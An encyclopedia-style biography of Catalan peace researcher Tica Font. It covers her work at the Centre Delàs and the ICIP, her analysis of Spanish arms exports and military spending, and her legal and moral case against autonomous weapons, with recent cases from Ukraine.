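# Tica Font: peace researcher, arms-trade analyst and critic of autonomous weapons

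## From physics to the direction of Catalan peace institutions

Tica Font (Vall d'Uixó, 1956) is a Spanish peace researcher who works on defence economics, the study of military budgets, the arms industry and the arms trade. She is president of the Centre Delàs d'Estudis per la Pau, an independent disarmament research centre in Barcelona that she helped to found. Until April 2017 she directed the Institut Català Internacional per la Pau (ICIP), a public peace institute that the Catalan Parliament created by law in 2007. She opposes European rearmament and campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

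Font took a degree in physics at the University of Valencia, according to Ara Balears' *Tica Font*, a 2026 newspaper interview. Her early jobs had little to do with weapons. The biographical note that introduces her interview with Íñiguez de Heredia (2024), in *Malos augurios para la paz*, lists three of them, without years: teaching in non-formal education, tutoring at UNED (Spain's national distance university) and working as an environmental officer at the Diputació de Barcelona (the provincial council). Her later career was in the Catalan peace movement, which is essential context for the institutions where she worked.

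### The peace movement and the Centre Delàs

The movement took shape at the end of the 1970s, as Spain was emerging from the Franco dictatorship. According to the preamble to *Ley 14/2007, de 5 de diciembre* (2007), the law that set up the ICIP, as published in the official gazette (BOE), it was among the most important social movements in contemporary Catalan history by the first half of the 1980s. Its themes included the military blocs, nuclear weapons, military spending and compulsory military service.

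Resistance to conscription is stronger evidence of the peace movement's strength than a law founding a peace institute, which can be expected to praise the movement. According to Barcelona Metròpolis, a city council magazine, the young Catalans who refused military service, as conscientious objectors or by open disobedience, came to outnumber those who did it. The magazine attributes this partly to the state's late and disorganised handling of objection, so not every refusal was a statement of pacifism.

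In 1988 activists launched the Campanya Contra el Comerç d'Armes (C3A, the Campaign Against the Arms Trade), which made the arms trade a target of its own. Jordi Armadans of the Fundació per la Pau, a Catalan peace foundation, recounts this history in the first issue of ICIP's online review, *Per la Pau / Peace in Progress* (2009). His foundation backed the C3A, as did Justícia i Pau, a Catholic association that works for peace and human rights. In the mid-1990s Amnesty International, Greenpeace, Intermón and Médecins Sans Frontières added direct political lobbying with a campaign called "Hi ha secrets que maten" (some secrets kill), which demanded that the Spanish government open its arms-trade records. After two more campaigns, Spain passed an arms-trade law at the end of 2007 that, in Armadans's view, removed much of the secrecy in place since 1986. Armadans, who took part in the movement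 himself, gives civil society most of the credit.

The Centre Delàs grew out of the C3A, and Font was one of its founders. It began in 1999 inside Justícia i Pau and later became independent, according to *Centre Delás Justicia i Pau* by IANSA, an international network of organisations working on small arms. The centre is named after Josep Manuel Delàs, a pacifist who was also a reserve army commander. He had belonged to the Democratic Military Union, a clandestine group of officers who wanted democracy in the last years of the dictatorship. He later chaired Justícia i Pau in Girona and, according to the International Peace Bureau's *Centre d Estudis per la Pau J M Delàs*, devoted the last part of his life to peace and non-violence. He died in the year the centre opened.

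The centre's researchers publish reports on military spending, military research, the manufacture and export of weapons, and the banks that finance arms companies. One report, on the financing of weapons used in Yemen, won a Spanish press prize for NGO research in 2021. The centre also publicly denounces governments that break international agreements they have signed.

Font described the centre's campaigning in *Tica Font*, an interview with Xarxanet, a Catalan portal for non-profit organisations. Her example was Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The centre takes part in the international debates and tries to reach universities, especially law and computer engineering faculties. It holds occasional sessions with members of the parliamentary defence committee. It also keeps in touch with the Spanish ambassador responsible for the subject,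 so that the government knows there is opposition at home.

### From a military parade to a public institute

The ICIP has a different origin, and part of it lies in a parade. In May 2000 the Spanish armed forces chose Barcelona for the Armed Forces Day procession. A platform of more than two hundred organisations answered with a Festival for the Culture of Peace and an anti-military camp in Plaça d'Espanya, and protesters covered the monument to General Prim with pacifist slogans. Barcelona Metròpolis describes these protests as the catalyst for the peace promotion law of 2003 and, through it, for the ICIP. (The magazine attributes the law to the Spanish Parliament. It was the Catalan Parliament that passed it, unanimously, in July 2003.)

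The preamble to the ICIP law also presents the 2003 law as a response to a demand from the peace movement, but its examples are the opposition to NATO membership and the mass mobilisations against the Gulf War and, in February 2003, the Iraq War. It does not mention the parade, so the magazine is the only source for the claim that the parade was the trigger. The two accounts are still compatible. The parade may well have brought the organisations together around a common demand, and the Iraq demonstrations, five months before the vote, would have made that demand hard for any party to refuse.

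The 2003 law provided for two bodies, a council and an institute. The Catalan Council for the Promotion of Peace, a consultative body that brings together the Catalan government, local authorities, parliamentary groups and peace organisations, was formed in July 2005. Parliament did not approve the law creating the institute until 28 November 2007. ICIP's *Creation* describes the institute as the first public institution of its kind in Spain. Its tasks include peace research, public education, training people for field work in peace processes, mediating in violent conflicts abroad, and advising Parliament and the government.

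Much of the law deals with keeping the institute independent of the government of the day. Parliament chose nine of the first board's twelve members and the government chose three, according to ICIP's *Board of Governors*. A later amendment reduced the board to ten members, seven of them chosen by Parliament. The Council draws up the list of candidates for the parliamentary seats. Under the amended text, a candidate needs a two-thirds majority and the support of at least three parliamentary groups, and cannot also be a minister, a legislator or a local councillor. The board appoints the director through an open competition and can dismiss her. She attends board meetings but has no vote.

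This makes the ICIP a very different employer from the Centre Delàs. The centre has about forty individual members, by the International Peace Bureau's count, and decides for itself which government or company to accuse. The ICIP receives money from the Catalan government's budget, is audited and presents an annual report to Parliament. It can carry out peace work assigned by the government, and it must advise public administrations as well as support the movements that criticise them. For someone with Font's background, the post offered resources and access that a campaigning centre rarely has, but it also meant working for a body that needs broad support across the parties.

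The contrast has limits, since the ICIP's founding law gives its main purpose as abolishing war as a way of settling conflicts. The two institutions also work together. In May 2026 they and the nonviolence institute NOVACT, also in Barcelona, presented an alliance called BCN4Peace, as NOVACT's *BCN4Peace launches in Barcelona with a conversation on democratic resistance and authoritarianism* (2026) reports.

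### Director of the ICIP

Font was already director in November 2009, when she signed an article in that role for the first issue of the ICIP's review. She argues that no one can be sure the manufacture of banned weapons stops once states have signed a treaty. The treaties on landmines and cluster bombs bind only the states that join them. A company in a signatory state must stop producing at home, but it can still transfer its technology abroad or buy shares in a foreign manufacturer.

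Her example was Expal, one of two Spanish companies that had made cluster bombs. After an arms fair in Rio de Janeiro in April 2009, Expal announced a collaboration contract with Imbel, a supplier of the army in Brazil, which had not signed the cluster-bomb treaty. The terms of the contract were unknown, and Font said explicitly that she was not claiming any cluster-bomb technology had been transferred, only that Spanish law would allow it. She asked the government to close the gap by prohibiting Spanish banks from financing or holding shares in foreign producers. The article is evidence that her public post did not silence her, since it names a Spanish company and criticises Spanish law in the institute's own publication.

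She also opened the institute's blog with a post titled "Mercenaries against Somalian pirates", which ICIP announced as an open reflection with many unresolved questions. In it she discussed the fishing fleet that worked in Somali waters under threat from pirates, and asked whether the state should help protect a private business.

The institute was still developing in these years. ICIP (2009) set out a strategic plan with six lines of work, three on final goals and three on the means to reach them. News items from around 2010 on ICIP's *Pressroom* page mention a specialised library about to open, a public art project on daily life in Gaza and a collection of resources on the political crisis in Côte d'Ivoire. The institute also took public positions, and its *Institutional documentation* includes a communiqué on Israel's attack on ships carrying humanitarian aid to Gaza.

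From 2011 the board gave an annual peace award, with a ceremony in the Catalan Parliament. The first went to Pepe Beúnza, Spain's first political conscientious objector. The 2013 winner was Jovan Divjak, a general who had organised the defence of Sarajevo during the siege of the 1990s.

Font's own part in this is hard to establish. By law the director runs the institute's activities, but the board approves the strategic plan and the yearly programme, and the president represents the institution. In 2009 the president was the international relations scholar Rafael Grasa. The articles Font signed are the safest evidence of her own views. At least one larger plan from the period seems to have fallen short. In 2010 the Escola de Cultura de Pau, a peace research school at the Autonomous University of Barcelona, expected to start gradually integrating into the ICIP, which would have given it stable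 public funding. In 2026 the school still appeared alongside the ICIP as a separate organisation.

Font left in April 2017, after more than seven years in the post. ICIP (2018) announced her successor, Kristian Herbolzheimer, only the following January, after a public competition with over 200 candidates. He came from the other main branch of peace work, having advised on peace processes in the Philippines, the Basque Country and Colombia, and worked for Conciliation Resources, a London organisation that supports peace initiatives.

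### Back to the Centre Delàs

Font has also been president of the Catalan Federation of Peace NGOs, a post that Ara Balears lists without dates. In early 2024 Íñiguez de Heredia introduced her as a founder of the Centre Delàs who now worked there as a researcher. Nora Miralles was then the centre's president and spoke in that capacity in the Catalan Parliament on 14 February 2024. Font was president by April 2025, when the Col·legi de Periodistes de Catalunya, the Catalan journalists' association, gave her that title at a debate on the European Union's plan to spend an additional 800 billion euros on defence. She has continued to work as a researcher while president. Her documented roles at the centre do not include director, a post she held at the ICIP.

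Miralles spoke at the public launch of the Catalan Forum for Peace, a two-year consultation that brought Font back into contact with her former institute. According to ICIP's *The Catalan Forum for Peace is born* (2024), the Catalan government, the Council for the Promotion of Peace, ICIP and the network of peace associations promoted the forum. They wanted to give Catalonia a public peace policy and to strengthen the peace organisations. The debates covered the culture of peace, security and justice, armed conflicts, global challenges, and the role of women in peace and security.

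Twenty years after the peace promotion law, Catalonia had a council and an institute but still no overall peace policy. At the launch, Arés Perceval, president of Lafede.cat, a federation of Catalan global justice organisations, called a policy backed by all parliamentary groups "a pending subject". The Forum closed in February 2026, and Xarxanet (2026) reports that it must now lead to a Country Director Plan for Peace, in effect a master plan for the government's peace work.

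On 28 February 2026 the participants gathered in Barcelona for a day of talks and workshops. The Centre Delàs helped organise four of the eight workshops, including one on emerging technologies, war and human rights. The programme listed Font as the representative of the social organisations on a panel with the mayor of Granollers, ICIP director Herbolzheimer, and officials responsible for development cooperation and universities.

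## Military spending, the arms trade and deterrence

Font bases her economic argument on the idea that governments prepare wars years before the fighting starts. She set this out around 2014, as director of the ICIP, in a booklet for Ciutats Constructores de Pau (Peace-Building Cities), a project that brought peace activists from conflict zones to Catalan towns. Before a war, she argued, the population has to believe, emotionally and rationally, that it has an enemy it must fight, while the state puts money and people into buying weapons and training soldiers. The media do much to shape public opinion. Each side spreads myths and half-truths, and calls a massacre in a market "collateral damage" when its own side commits it.

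In her 2026 interview with Ara Balears, she applied this to European rearmament. She argues that since the invasion of Ukraine, governments have needed Russia as an enemy to justify raising defence budgets every year. Once the public accepts the threat, the state puts the economy into "war mode" and gives priority to arms factories and new weapons. It funds this with public debt and cuts to pensions, health care, education and benefits. After that, in her view, war "ends up being inevitable". Some European ministers and generals predict a Russian invasion in 2030, and she answers that the four years available to prepare for a war can also be used to prevent it.

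Spain's rearmament only partly supports the claim that social spending pays for the weapons. In April 2025 the government added 10.471 billion euros to defence and promised not to raise taxes, take on extra debt or cut social spending. In the Centre Delàs working paper *El gasto militar y el rearme de España en 2025*, Ortega and Sánchez (2025) list the main sources as EU pandemic-recovery funds, a fund that finances the regions, the contingency fund, the Ministry of Industry, and money that ministries had not spent. They name no social programme that lost funding that year, but they expect cuts in later budgets and argue that the money could have gone to health or housing. Font also says that NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, wants Europeans to accept becoming poorer and living shorter lives. Ortega and Sánchez report a milder demand from him, for sacrifices in health, pensions and other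 social spending.

The word "inevitable" is harder to defend, because the United States and the Soviet Union armed against each other for four decades without fighting each other directly. It is more plausible that large arsenals and a frightened public leave governments less room to back down in a crisis. This weaker claim would be enough to support Font's practical conclusion that Europe should use the years before 2030 for diplomacy.

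### Deterrence as a spiral

Governments justify the new spending as deterrence, or preventing an attack by showing that they have the force to answer it. Font calls this a psychological game in which one side displays powerful weapons, the other claims to have better ones, and the threat between them becomes more constant. In her 2024 interview with Íñiguez de Heredia, she said she saw the same reasoning in the documents NATO approved in the summer of 2022. As she reads them, the alliance must show more military capacity than its rival and be able to endure long wars. She expected this to justify years of military investment as the United States and China compete for world leadership.

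Supporters of rearmament also recognise this mechanism. Salvador Sánchez Tapia, a retired brigadier general who teaches at the University of Navarra, opens his article in *La cuestión del 5%* (Center for Global Affairs & Strategic Studies, 2026) by saying that Europe is in a classic security dilemma. In such a dilemma, a state arms to protect itself, its neighbour sees a threat and arms as well, and both may end up less safe.

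They disagree about what drives the spiral. Font says the United States never wanted good relations between Europe and Russia, and she asks for a neighbourly relationship in which neither side interferes in the other's affairs. Sánchez Tapia says Russia built up resentment and weapons over two decades because it wanted recognition as a great power. He quotes the 2007 Munich speech in which Vladimir Putin complained that NATO had put frontline forces on Russia's borders. The speech fits both accounts, since Putin could have been expressing a fear that restraint might calm or giving a pretext for expansion.

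### Arms exports and official secrecy

Font's most detailed research is on the arms trade. In 2011 the Centre Delàs published two of her studies, and both name her as director of the ICIP and a researcher at the centre. *Exportaciones españolas de armamento 2000-2009* (Font, 2011) reported record exports of 1.347 billion euros for 2009. Eight months later, *El controvertido comercio de armas español, un negocio secreto 2001-2010* (Font and Benítez, 2011) extended the analysis to 2010.

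They compiled a ten-year series from the Ministry of Industry's annual statistics, which give the value of exports by country and type of equipment, and took the figures for small arms from a customs database. They then compared the destinations with the grounds for refusing an export set out in Spain's 2007 arms-trade law and a 2008 EU common position. Economistas sin Fronteras (2025), a Spanish association of economists, lists the eight EU criteria in a dossier to which Font contributed. The criteria include embargoes, human rights and armed conflict in the destination country, and the risk that the weapons will be diverted.

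Spain exported 1.128 billion euros of defence equipment in 2010. This was 16% less than in 2009 but almost five times the 2001 figure, not adjusted for inflation. NATO countries bought 52% of it. Font and Benítez named fifteen destinations where they thought the sales clearly broke the rules, among them Colombia, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela. The government refused only two defence exports that year, an armoured vehicle for Guinea and hunting cartridges for Guinea-Bissau.

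Two cases show what Font and Benítez thought was wrong with the system. In 2011, Gaddafi's forces used Spanish cluster bombs against Libyan rebels. The manufacturer, Instalaza, had exported them in 2008, and the official statistics had counted them under "bombs, torpedoes, rockets and missiles", a category too broad to reveal what they were. In the other case, Venezuela received two patrol ships worth 212 million euros. The Spanish and Venezuelan governments had agreed the sale years earlier, but the export licence came only at delivery, when a refusal would have wasted years of work. Font and Benítez wanted the licensing decision to come before production starts.

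The minutes of the meetings that approve or refuse arms exports were secret, although the Official Secrets Act allows classification only where publication could endanger the state. Yet the government published the weapon and destination for some sales. For ships and aircraft, anyone could also work out the manufacturer, because Spain had only one manufacturer of each. Font and Benítez concluded that the government was applying the act arbitrarily to hide its decisions from citizens.

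They wrongly predicted that the financial crisis would reduce arms sales in the following years. *'Bu$in€ss as usual'* (Font, Melero and Pozo, 2024) puts exports at 4.091 billion euros in 2022, and its data imply an average of well over 3 billion a year from 2013. Saudi Arabia has been the largest customer over the last five years, with 28% of sales, according to El Cronista's *España aumenta sus exportaciones de armas*.

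In 2022 the government granted 2,048 export licences and refused one, for 670 sporting pistols to Pakistan. Font and colleagues say that only a lack of political will can explain this. Other reasons are possible, since 62% of the exports went to EU and NATO countries and companies may not apply for licences they expect to be refused. The approvals for the Middle East are harder to explain. The region took 23% of the exports, including three corvettes for Saudi Arabia worth 793 million euros.

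In 2026 Font made the broader complaint that arms exports fall under the Official Secrets Act. This claim needs qualifying, because her own studies use published government data. The 2007 law requires the government to report to Congress every six months, and the Secretaría de Estado de Comercio's *Estadísticas españolas de exportación de material de defensa y doble uso* (2026) covers the first half of 2025. In a March 2026 session of the Congreso de los Diputados, a government representative called the law one of the strictest and most complete of its kind.

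Parliament's defence committee received the 2023 export figures about fifteen months late, and its chairman passed on the members' displeasure, according to Atalayar's *The Secretary of State for Trade now reports that Spanish arms exports*. Amnistía Internacional's *La política del avestruz* (2021) had also called for an end to the secrecy. Font's documented contact with parliament is informal, through the Centre Delàs's occasional sessions with committee members.

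The Spanish government said it had granted no new licences for arms exports to Israel since 7 October 2023, but Font and colleagues found that a company in Palencia shipped 987,000 euros of ammunition there that November. Both can be true if the shipment used an older licence. A later Centre Delàs report found that Israel had recorded arms purchases from Spain worth five times what Spanish trade data showed. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez called the report's data imprecise, according to La Marea's *Israel registra 88 envíos de armas de España por 5,3 millones* (2025). Font says a decree now keeps the defence ministry's contracts with Israel off the public procurement platform.

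### Checking her European figures

Font says that the 27 EU countries spend three times as much on their armed forces as Russia. Ortega and Sánchez use data from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks military spending, and give 341.6 billion dollars for the EU in 2024 and 453.4 billion for NATO's European members. Sánchez Tapia, also citing SIPRI, puts Russia at an estimated 149 billion. By these figures, the EU spends about 2.3 times as much as Russia, and only the European NATO members, which include the United Kingdom and Norway, spend three times as much. The confusion may come from the working paper, which in one sentence gives Russia's spending as 109 million dollars, evidently meaning billion. With that figure, the EU would spend three times as much as Russia.

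She also describes the EU's 800 billion euros as money that states will spend on top of their defence budgets. But in the European Commission's plan, as Ortega and Sánchez describe it, common debt would finance 150 billion euros, and member states were to find the other 650 billion themselves over four years, helped by looser deficit rules. The total is therefore better read as a target than as a budget. Her objection that nobody has explained how the money will be spent is also too strong, because the options under discussion included making at least 40% of purchases jointly.

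Citing Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, Font says that 80% of the arms Europe buys come from abroad, and 70% from the United States alone. Ortega and Sánchez give a similar US share of 65%. Font then predicts that 70% of the 800 billion will go to the United States. Her prediction assumes that all the money will buy weapons and that buying habits will stay the same, although one proposal would reserve half of national defence budgets for European-made arms.

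The working paper lists 53.4 billion euros of major Spanish arms programmes, most of them already led by European companies such as Airbus and Navantia. US companies lead programmes worth less than a fifth of the total, even counting General Dynamics, which builds armoured vehicles in Spain.

### How much does Spain spend?

Font says that Spain's defence budget has been 14 billion euros since 2023 and that the government had spent 33 billion by the end of 2025 "through credit modifications". Both totals match official figures, but her explanation is incomplete. The budget was 14.454 billion, and the modifications approved by late April 2025 added 14.452 billion, bringing the total to 28.9 billion. To reach 33.123 billion, or 2% of GDP, the government also counted military items in other ministries for the first time, without specifying which.

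The Centre Delàs reached 40.457 billion by adding up all the items it considers military:

| Item, 2025 | Million euros |
|---|---:|
| Ministry of Defence, its agencies and the intelligence service | 14,453.83 |
| Increases approved during the year, to 28 April | 14,451.66 |
| Military pensions | 4,015.09 |
| Guardia Civil, a police force with military status | 3,672.03 |
| Interest on public debt (estimated share) | 1,484.00 |
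| Military research credits, Ministry of Industry | 1,364.15 |
| Health and social insurance for the military | 699.99 |
| International military organisations | 236.00 |
| War pensions | 81.09 |
| **Total** | **40,457.84** |

The centre's total is 2.48% of the 1.633 trillion euros of GDP forecast for 2025. It can't be reconciled line by line with the government's total while the government's list remains unknown. But the gap is 7.3 billion euros, and two debatable items in the centre's total, the Guardia Civil and the debt interest, come to 5.2 billion. Without them, the centre's total would be about 2.16% of GDP. Ara's *Spanish military spending will exceed 40.457 billion euros* (2025) says the centre applied NATO's own criteria, but Ortega and Sánchez refer to their own usual criteria. Their total is best understood as a broad estimate of what military activity costs the state.

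Font says that military spending of 3.5% of GDP by 2035 would cost Spain 80 billion euros a year, and 5% would cost 114 billion. Both figures imply a GDP of about 2.3 trillion euros, roughly 40% above the 2025 forecast, so she must be using a projection to 2035. The projection is reasonable, since it requires growth of about 3.4% a year including inflation. At the 2025 level of GDP, the same percentages would cost 57 and 82 billion euros.

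She calls the 3.5% an EU commitment, but both percentages come from the NATO summit in The Hague in June 2025, where the allies agreed on 5% of GDP, with 3.5% for defence itself and 1.5% for related security spending. Spain did not block the declaration, but it wrote to Rutte that it would not commit to 5%, and it maintains that 2.1% is enough to provide the forces NATO asks of it. Some allies reply that the 5% binds everyone. Font's 80 and 114 billion are therefore what it would cost to meet a NATO target that the Spanish government has not accepted.

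The April 2025 plan did not go to a vote in Congress, although the defence minister was called to explain it to the defence committee on 30 June, according to the agenda of the Congreso de los Diputados (2025). Sánchez Tapia wants Spain to spend more on defence but shares Font's concern about parliamentary control, objecting that financing defence in this way deprives citizens of a public debate.

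### The case for rearming, and her replies

Supporters of rearmament can reasonably answer the comparison with Russia by pointing out that a euro buys more there. Font herself puts the German Leopard at 28 million euros and the Russian tank at 4 million. If each side spent its whole budget on tanks at those prices, Russia could buy about three times as many as the EU, despite spending less than half as much. This shows that spending totals alone cannot prove Europe is safe, though it doesn't measure military strength, since real budgets also pay for salaries, fuel and aircraft, and a Leopard may be the better tank.

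Europe also divides its money among 27 armies with different equipment and separate commands, as Font herself points out. She calls it a brutal waste for each country to prepare alone for war against Russia, and argues that a single army and a single arms market would cost less. This is her best reply, because it accepts that Europe gets poor value from its spending and offers a remedy other than a larger budget. But governments would need to agree on who can send a common army to war, which could take longer than the four years she mentions. If that army made Europe stronger, it could also alarm Russia, as her account of deterrence predicts.

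The third argument is that weakness invites attack. Sánchez Tapia points out that Russia has the world's largest nuclear arsenal and that its military spending rose from 84.5 billion dollars in 2014 to 149 billion in 2024, despite the war and sanctions. Only eight NATO countries had reached the alliance's 2% target when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. He argues that, with the United States turning towards Asia, countries that spend too little make deterrence less credible and take on risks that the alliance may not cover.

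Font replies that Russia has failed to win in Ukraine after four years, so there is little reason to be sure it would attack the rest of Europe. That failure bears on how strong Russia is, and Sánchez Tapia concedes that the war has exposed much of Russia's military display as propaganda. But European governments supplied Ukraine with weapons, so Russia's failure is also evidence that arming a country can stop an invader, which weakens Font's case against deterrence.

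Her economic argument is stronger. She doubts that rearmament will make Europe richer, given how much it imports and how expensive its weapons are. According to US research cited by Ortega and Sánchez, a billion dollars of military spending creates 11,600 jobs, compared with 20,000 in health care and 29,000 in schools. These figures weaken the case for rearmament as a way to create jobs, but a government that believes an attack is likely would still have reason to pay for it.

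### Where the new money goes

In 2024 Font said that states were spending new military money on more weapons, more factory capacity and new technologies. They were paying for more capacity because the war in Ukraine had convinced the EU that its industry could not produce missiles and ammunition as fast as armies use them in a war. The technology spending was meant both to improve existing weapons and to develop new ones that use artificial intelligence. Font linked this technology spending to the belief that the West owes its power to technological superiority and must stay ahead of China to keep it.

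Spain's 2025 plan fits that description. It assigned 3.26 billion euros to telecommunications and cybersecurity and 1.96 billion to a category called instruments of defence and deterrence. The division is rough, because Ortega and Sánchez suspect that the government placed some weapons under other headings. They found a laser targeting device for fighter aircraft listed as an improvement in training.

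Font has followed public funding for this research for years. In her February 2011 study, she cited a report by the Spanish embassy's commercial office in Tel Aviv that Israeli military companies wanted contracts in EU-funded security research. According to the same report, the first drone that the Spanish army deployed in Afghanistan came from Spanish-Israeli cooperation. In the interview with Xarxanet, she later criticised the EU's first budget with a chapter for defence. One part of the chapter subsidises weapons purchases by member states. Another helps companies develop military technology, and the EU lists the kinds of research it wants.

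## What an autonomous weapon is, and whether it can obey the laws of war

Font has written since 2014 about weapons that choose their own targets, one of the military technologies she sees governments paying for. The ICIP, which she then directed, published *El arma de moda* (2014), ten studies of armed drones that grew largely out of a research seminar in Barcelona. Font is not among the eleven authors. Two of them, Javier Alcalde and Pablo Aguiar, concluded that an armed drone is not illegal in itself and that states need a global rule on how to use it. By contrast, they considered landmines and cluster bombs inherently contrary to humanitarian law.

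Font (2014) took a similar view of drones in an essay at the end of the year, *Nuevas formas de guerra y de control de la población*. She wrote that the real problem with remotely piloted drones was their use, because the United States was killing suspects without trial, sometimes in countries that had not consented. But she argued that the "lethal autonomous robots" she expected to follow should themselves be illegal if their algorithms could not guarantee respect for international humanitarian law, which limits how wars may be fought.

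In 2019 she co-wrote the Centre Delàs's report no. 39, on armed and autonomous drones, with Pere Brunet, Xavi Mojal and Joaquín Rodríguez. In 2021 she, Brunet and Rodríguez produced a booklet of questions and answers for the Stop Killer Robots campaign. Her most complete treatment of the subject is *Inteligencia artificial y armas autónomas* (Font, 2024), an article in issue 164 of the journal PAPELES, which cites report no. 39 and two chapters of the ICIP volume. Its legal and moral arguments are largely those of her 2014 essay, but it describes weapons that act on what a neural network has learned from data, where the essay described robots that follow a program.

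### Fixed rules and learned models

Font distinguishes automated from autonomous weapons by how they make decisions. An automated weapon follows exact rules that people wrote in advance. A warship's missile-defence system, for example, detects an incoming missile by radar and fires once the missile is within a set distance. If the system fails, engineers can find and correct the faulty parameter.

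As Font uses the term, an autonomous weapon relies on a deep neural network with hundreds of millions of parameters. Training adjusts these parameters to fit a huge set of examples, but some error always remains, and nobody can say which part of the network caused a particular mistake.

In an interview with Xarxanet, Font compared autonomous weapons with two everyday technologies. A washing machine follows set steps and does not decide whether the laundry needs spinning. Translation software is useful, but everyone knows that a person has to check the result. An autonomous weapon is like translation software that nobody checks, and its mistakes can kill people.

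Font also divides an attack into five tasks, with English names taken from military usage:

- **Find:** draw up a list of possible targets.
- **Fix:** select one of them. (Military manuals normally use the word for establishing a target's exact position.)
- **Track:** keep the target located, and follow it if it moves.
- **Target:** decide to attack.
- **Engage:** carry out the attack.

She calls the "fix" and "target" steps critical because soldiers perform both in all conventional systems. In an autonomous weapon, no human supervises any of the five steps.

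This gives her two tests, whether the weapon uses a learned model and whether a human takes the critical decisions, which can give different results. South Korea and Israel have used sentry guns on borders and walls. The guns detect someone approaching, give a warning, and fire if the person does not turn back. Font calls them automated because they tell people from animals by preset rules about height, body shape and speed, but she also writes that they can respond without a human order. A rule about height and speed cannot recognise a person who is lost or trying to surrender, so her main legal objection applies to these guns even though her definition excludes them.

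Exact rules can also be badly chosen. In 2003 a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew. The British inquiry partly blamed the very broad threat criteria programmed into the system. The investigators could at least identify the fault, which supports Font's point that fixed rules are easier to explain and correct.

Font gives loitering munitions, which wait over an area until a target is found, as an example of autonomous weapons that already exist, but also says that the operator stays involved throughout and decides on the attack. By her own definition, a munition used in this way is not autonomous. Brunet, in *Componentes tecnológicos de la nueva militarización* (2022), avoids this problem by separating what a weapon is built to do from how an army uses it. The Israeli Harop drone can operate under human control or autonomously, depending on which software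 is active.

Brunet also describes drones that propose a target and give the operator a limited time to accept or reject it. Font's definition excludes these too, since a human approves the attack. But Brunet warns of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without checking whether it is plausible. An operator with a few seconds and a video image may have nothing to check the proposal against, in which case the approval provides little of the review that Font considers essential.

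In its May 2021 position, the International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon more simply, as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. Someone activates it, and it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a "target profile". The definition does not mention learning, so it includes some weapons that Font calls automated.

| Weapon | Who or what selects the target | Font's definition | Red Cross definition |
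|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence in automatic mode | Fixed rules | Automated | Autonomous |
| Sentry gun firing without approval | Fixed rules | Automated | Autonomous |
| Loitering munition under an operator's control | Operator | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Software that proposes targets | Software, with human approval | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Drone that picks its own target with a learned model | Learned model | Autonomous | Autonomous |

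Font cites the Red Cross position, and the legal part of her article describes autonomous weapons in similar terms, including the target profile. The Red Cross definition suits a legal argument better, because the law protects civilians regardless of how the software was made. Font's own definition is more useful for explaining why a machine-learning system is hard to test before use and hard to investigate after a mistake.

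### Evidence from Ukraine

Font told Xarxanet she was almost certain that autonomous armed drones had been used in Ukraine, but had no fieldwork to confirm it. Evidence became public in June 2026, when a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry told New Scientist about a test of drones set to destroy anything in a given area. The test took place near the contested town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 and killed Russian soldiers, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Ukraine bans its drones from making the final decision to target people without a human, although officials were discussing looser rules, Tom's Hardware reported.

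The second case involves civilians. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators told the New York Times that the drone had selected its final target without an operator, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises their evidence. The drones had no antennas for contact with an operator, and none was transmitting radio signals. They carried minicomputers costing a few hundred dollars, with terrain images for navigation and code that, according to the investigators, showed which kinds of target the drones had been trained to recognise. The investigators believe that an operator programmes the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where it picks out an object such as a propane tank.

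The investigators belong to one side in the war. The newspaper's reporters photographed the computers in two similar drones, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), that drone crashed into a wall and the debris killed the victims. The deaths may therefore have resulted from a navigation error rather than a mistake in recognising the target. Other drones in the attack failed to explode.

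Most robotic fighting in Ukraine still depends on human operators. North of Dobropillya, Ukrainian forces killed a five-man Russian squad with three aerial drones and two armed ground vehicles, without sending any soldiers. Drone operators controlled all five machines (Noone, 2026, *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line*), so neither Font nor the Red Cross would call them autonomous. The cases from Chasiv Yar and Zaporizhzhia show that armies have begun to remove humans from the decision to attack, but they are too few to show how often autonomous weapons hit the wrong target.

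### Who answers for a mistake

Font asks whether autonomous weapons can comply with existing law, rather than how the law should adapt to them. She argues that nobody can be held responsible for what the weapons do, and that they cannot make the distinctions the law requires or judge proportionality. She concludes that they are indiscriminate and should be illegal.

Font asks who would be held responsible for an attack on a market or a school: the programmer, the manufacturer, the officer in charge or the politician who authorised the weapon. The machine has no legal personality, and she asked Xarxanet whether its punishment would be to be sent for recycling. She accepts that the officer would be the first candidate, but thinks that courts would convict only if prosecutors could prove recklessness. Otherwise, she argues, no one would be punished, and the victims would lose their right to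 truth, justice and reparation.

An obvious objection is that missiles are not punished either, and the law already applies to the people who launch an attack. A commander who sends a weapon into a crowded town knowing that it cannot recognise civilians can be guilty of a war crime. In Zaporizhzhia, if the Ukrainian account is right, somebody chose a petrol station as the destination. Font's own view that learned systems always carry a significant risk of error strengthens the objection, because if she is right, a commander can hardly claim that an error was unforeseeable.

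A gap in criminal liability remains because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and carelessness is often not enough. The rules that hold commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes also fit poorly, since a machine cannot commit a crime. But states have to pay compensation for violations by their armed forces even when no individual is guilty. So Font is right that criminal convictions would be difficult, but wrong to suggest that victims lose every legal claim.

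### The shepherd and the fighter

Distinction is the duty to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects. Font gives the example of a Pashtun shepherd with a Kalashnikov and an armed member of the Taliban, who may look the same to a camera but differ in what they intend to do. A weapon would also have to recognise fighters who are wounded or surrendering, whom the law protects, and to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening enemy. She considers this kind of understanding difficult or impossible for an algorithm.

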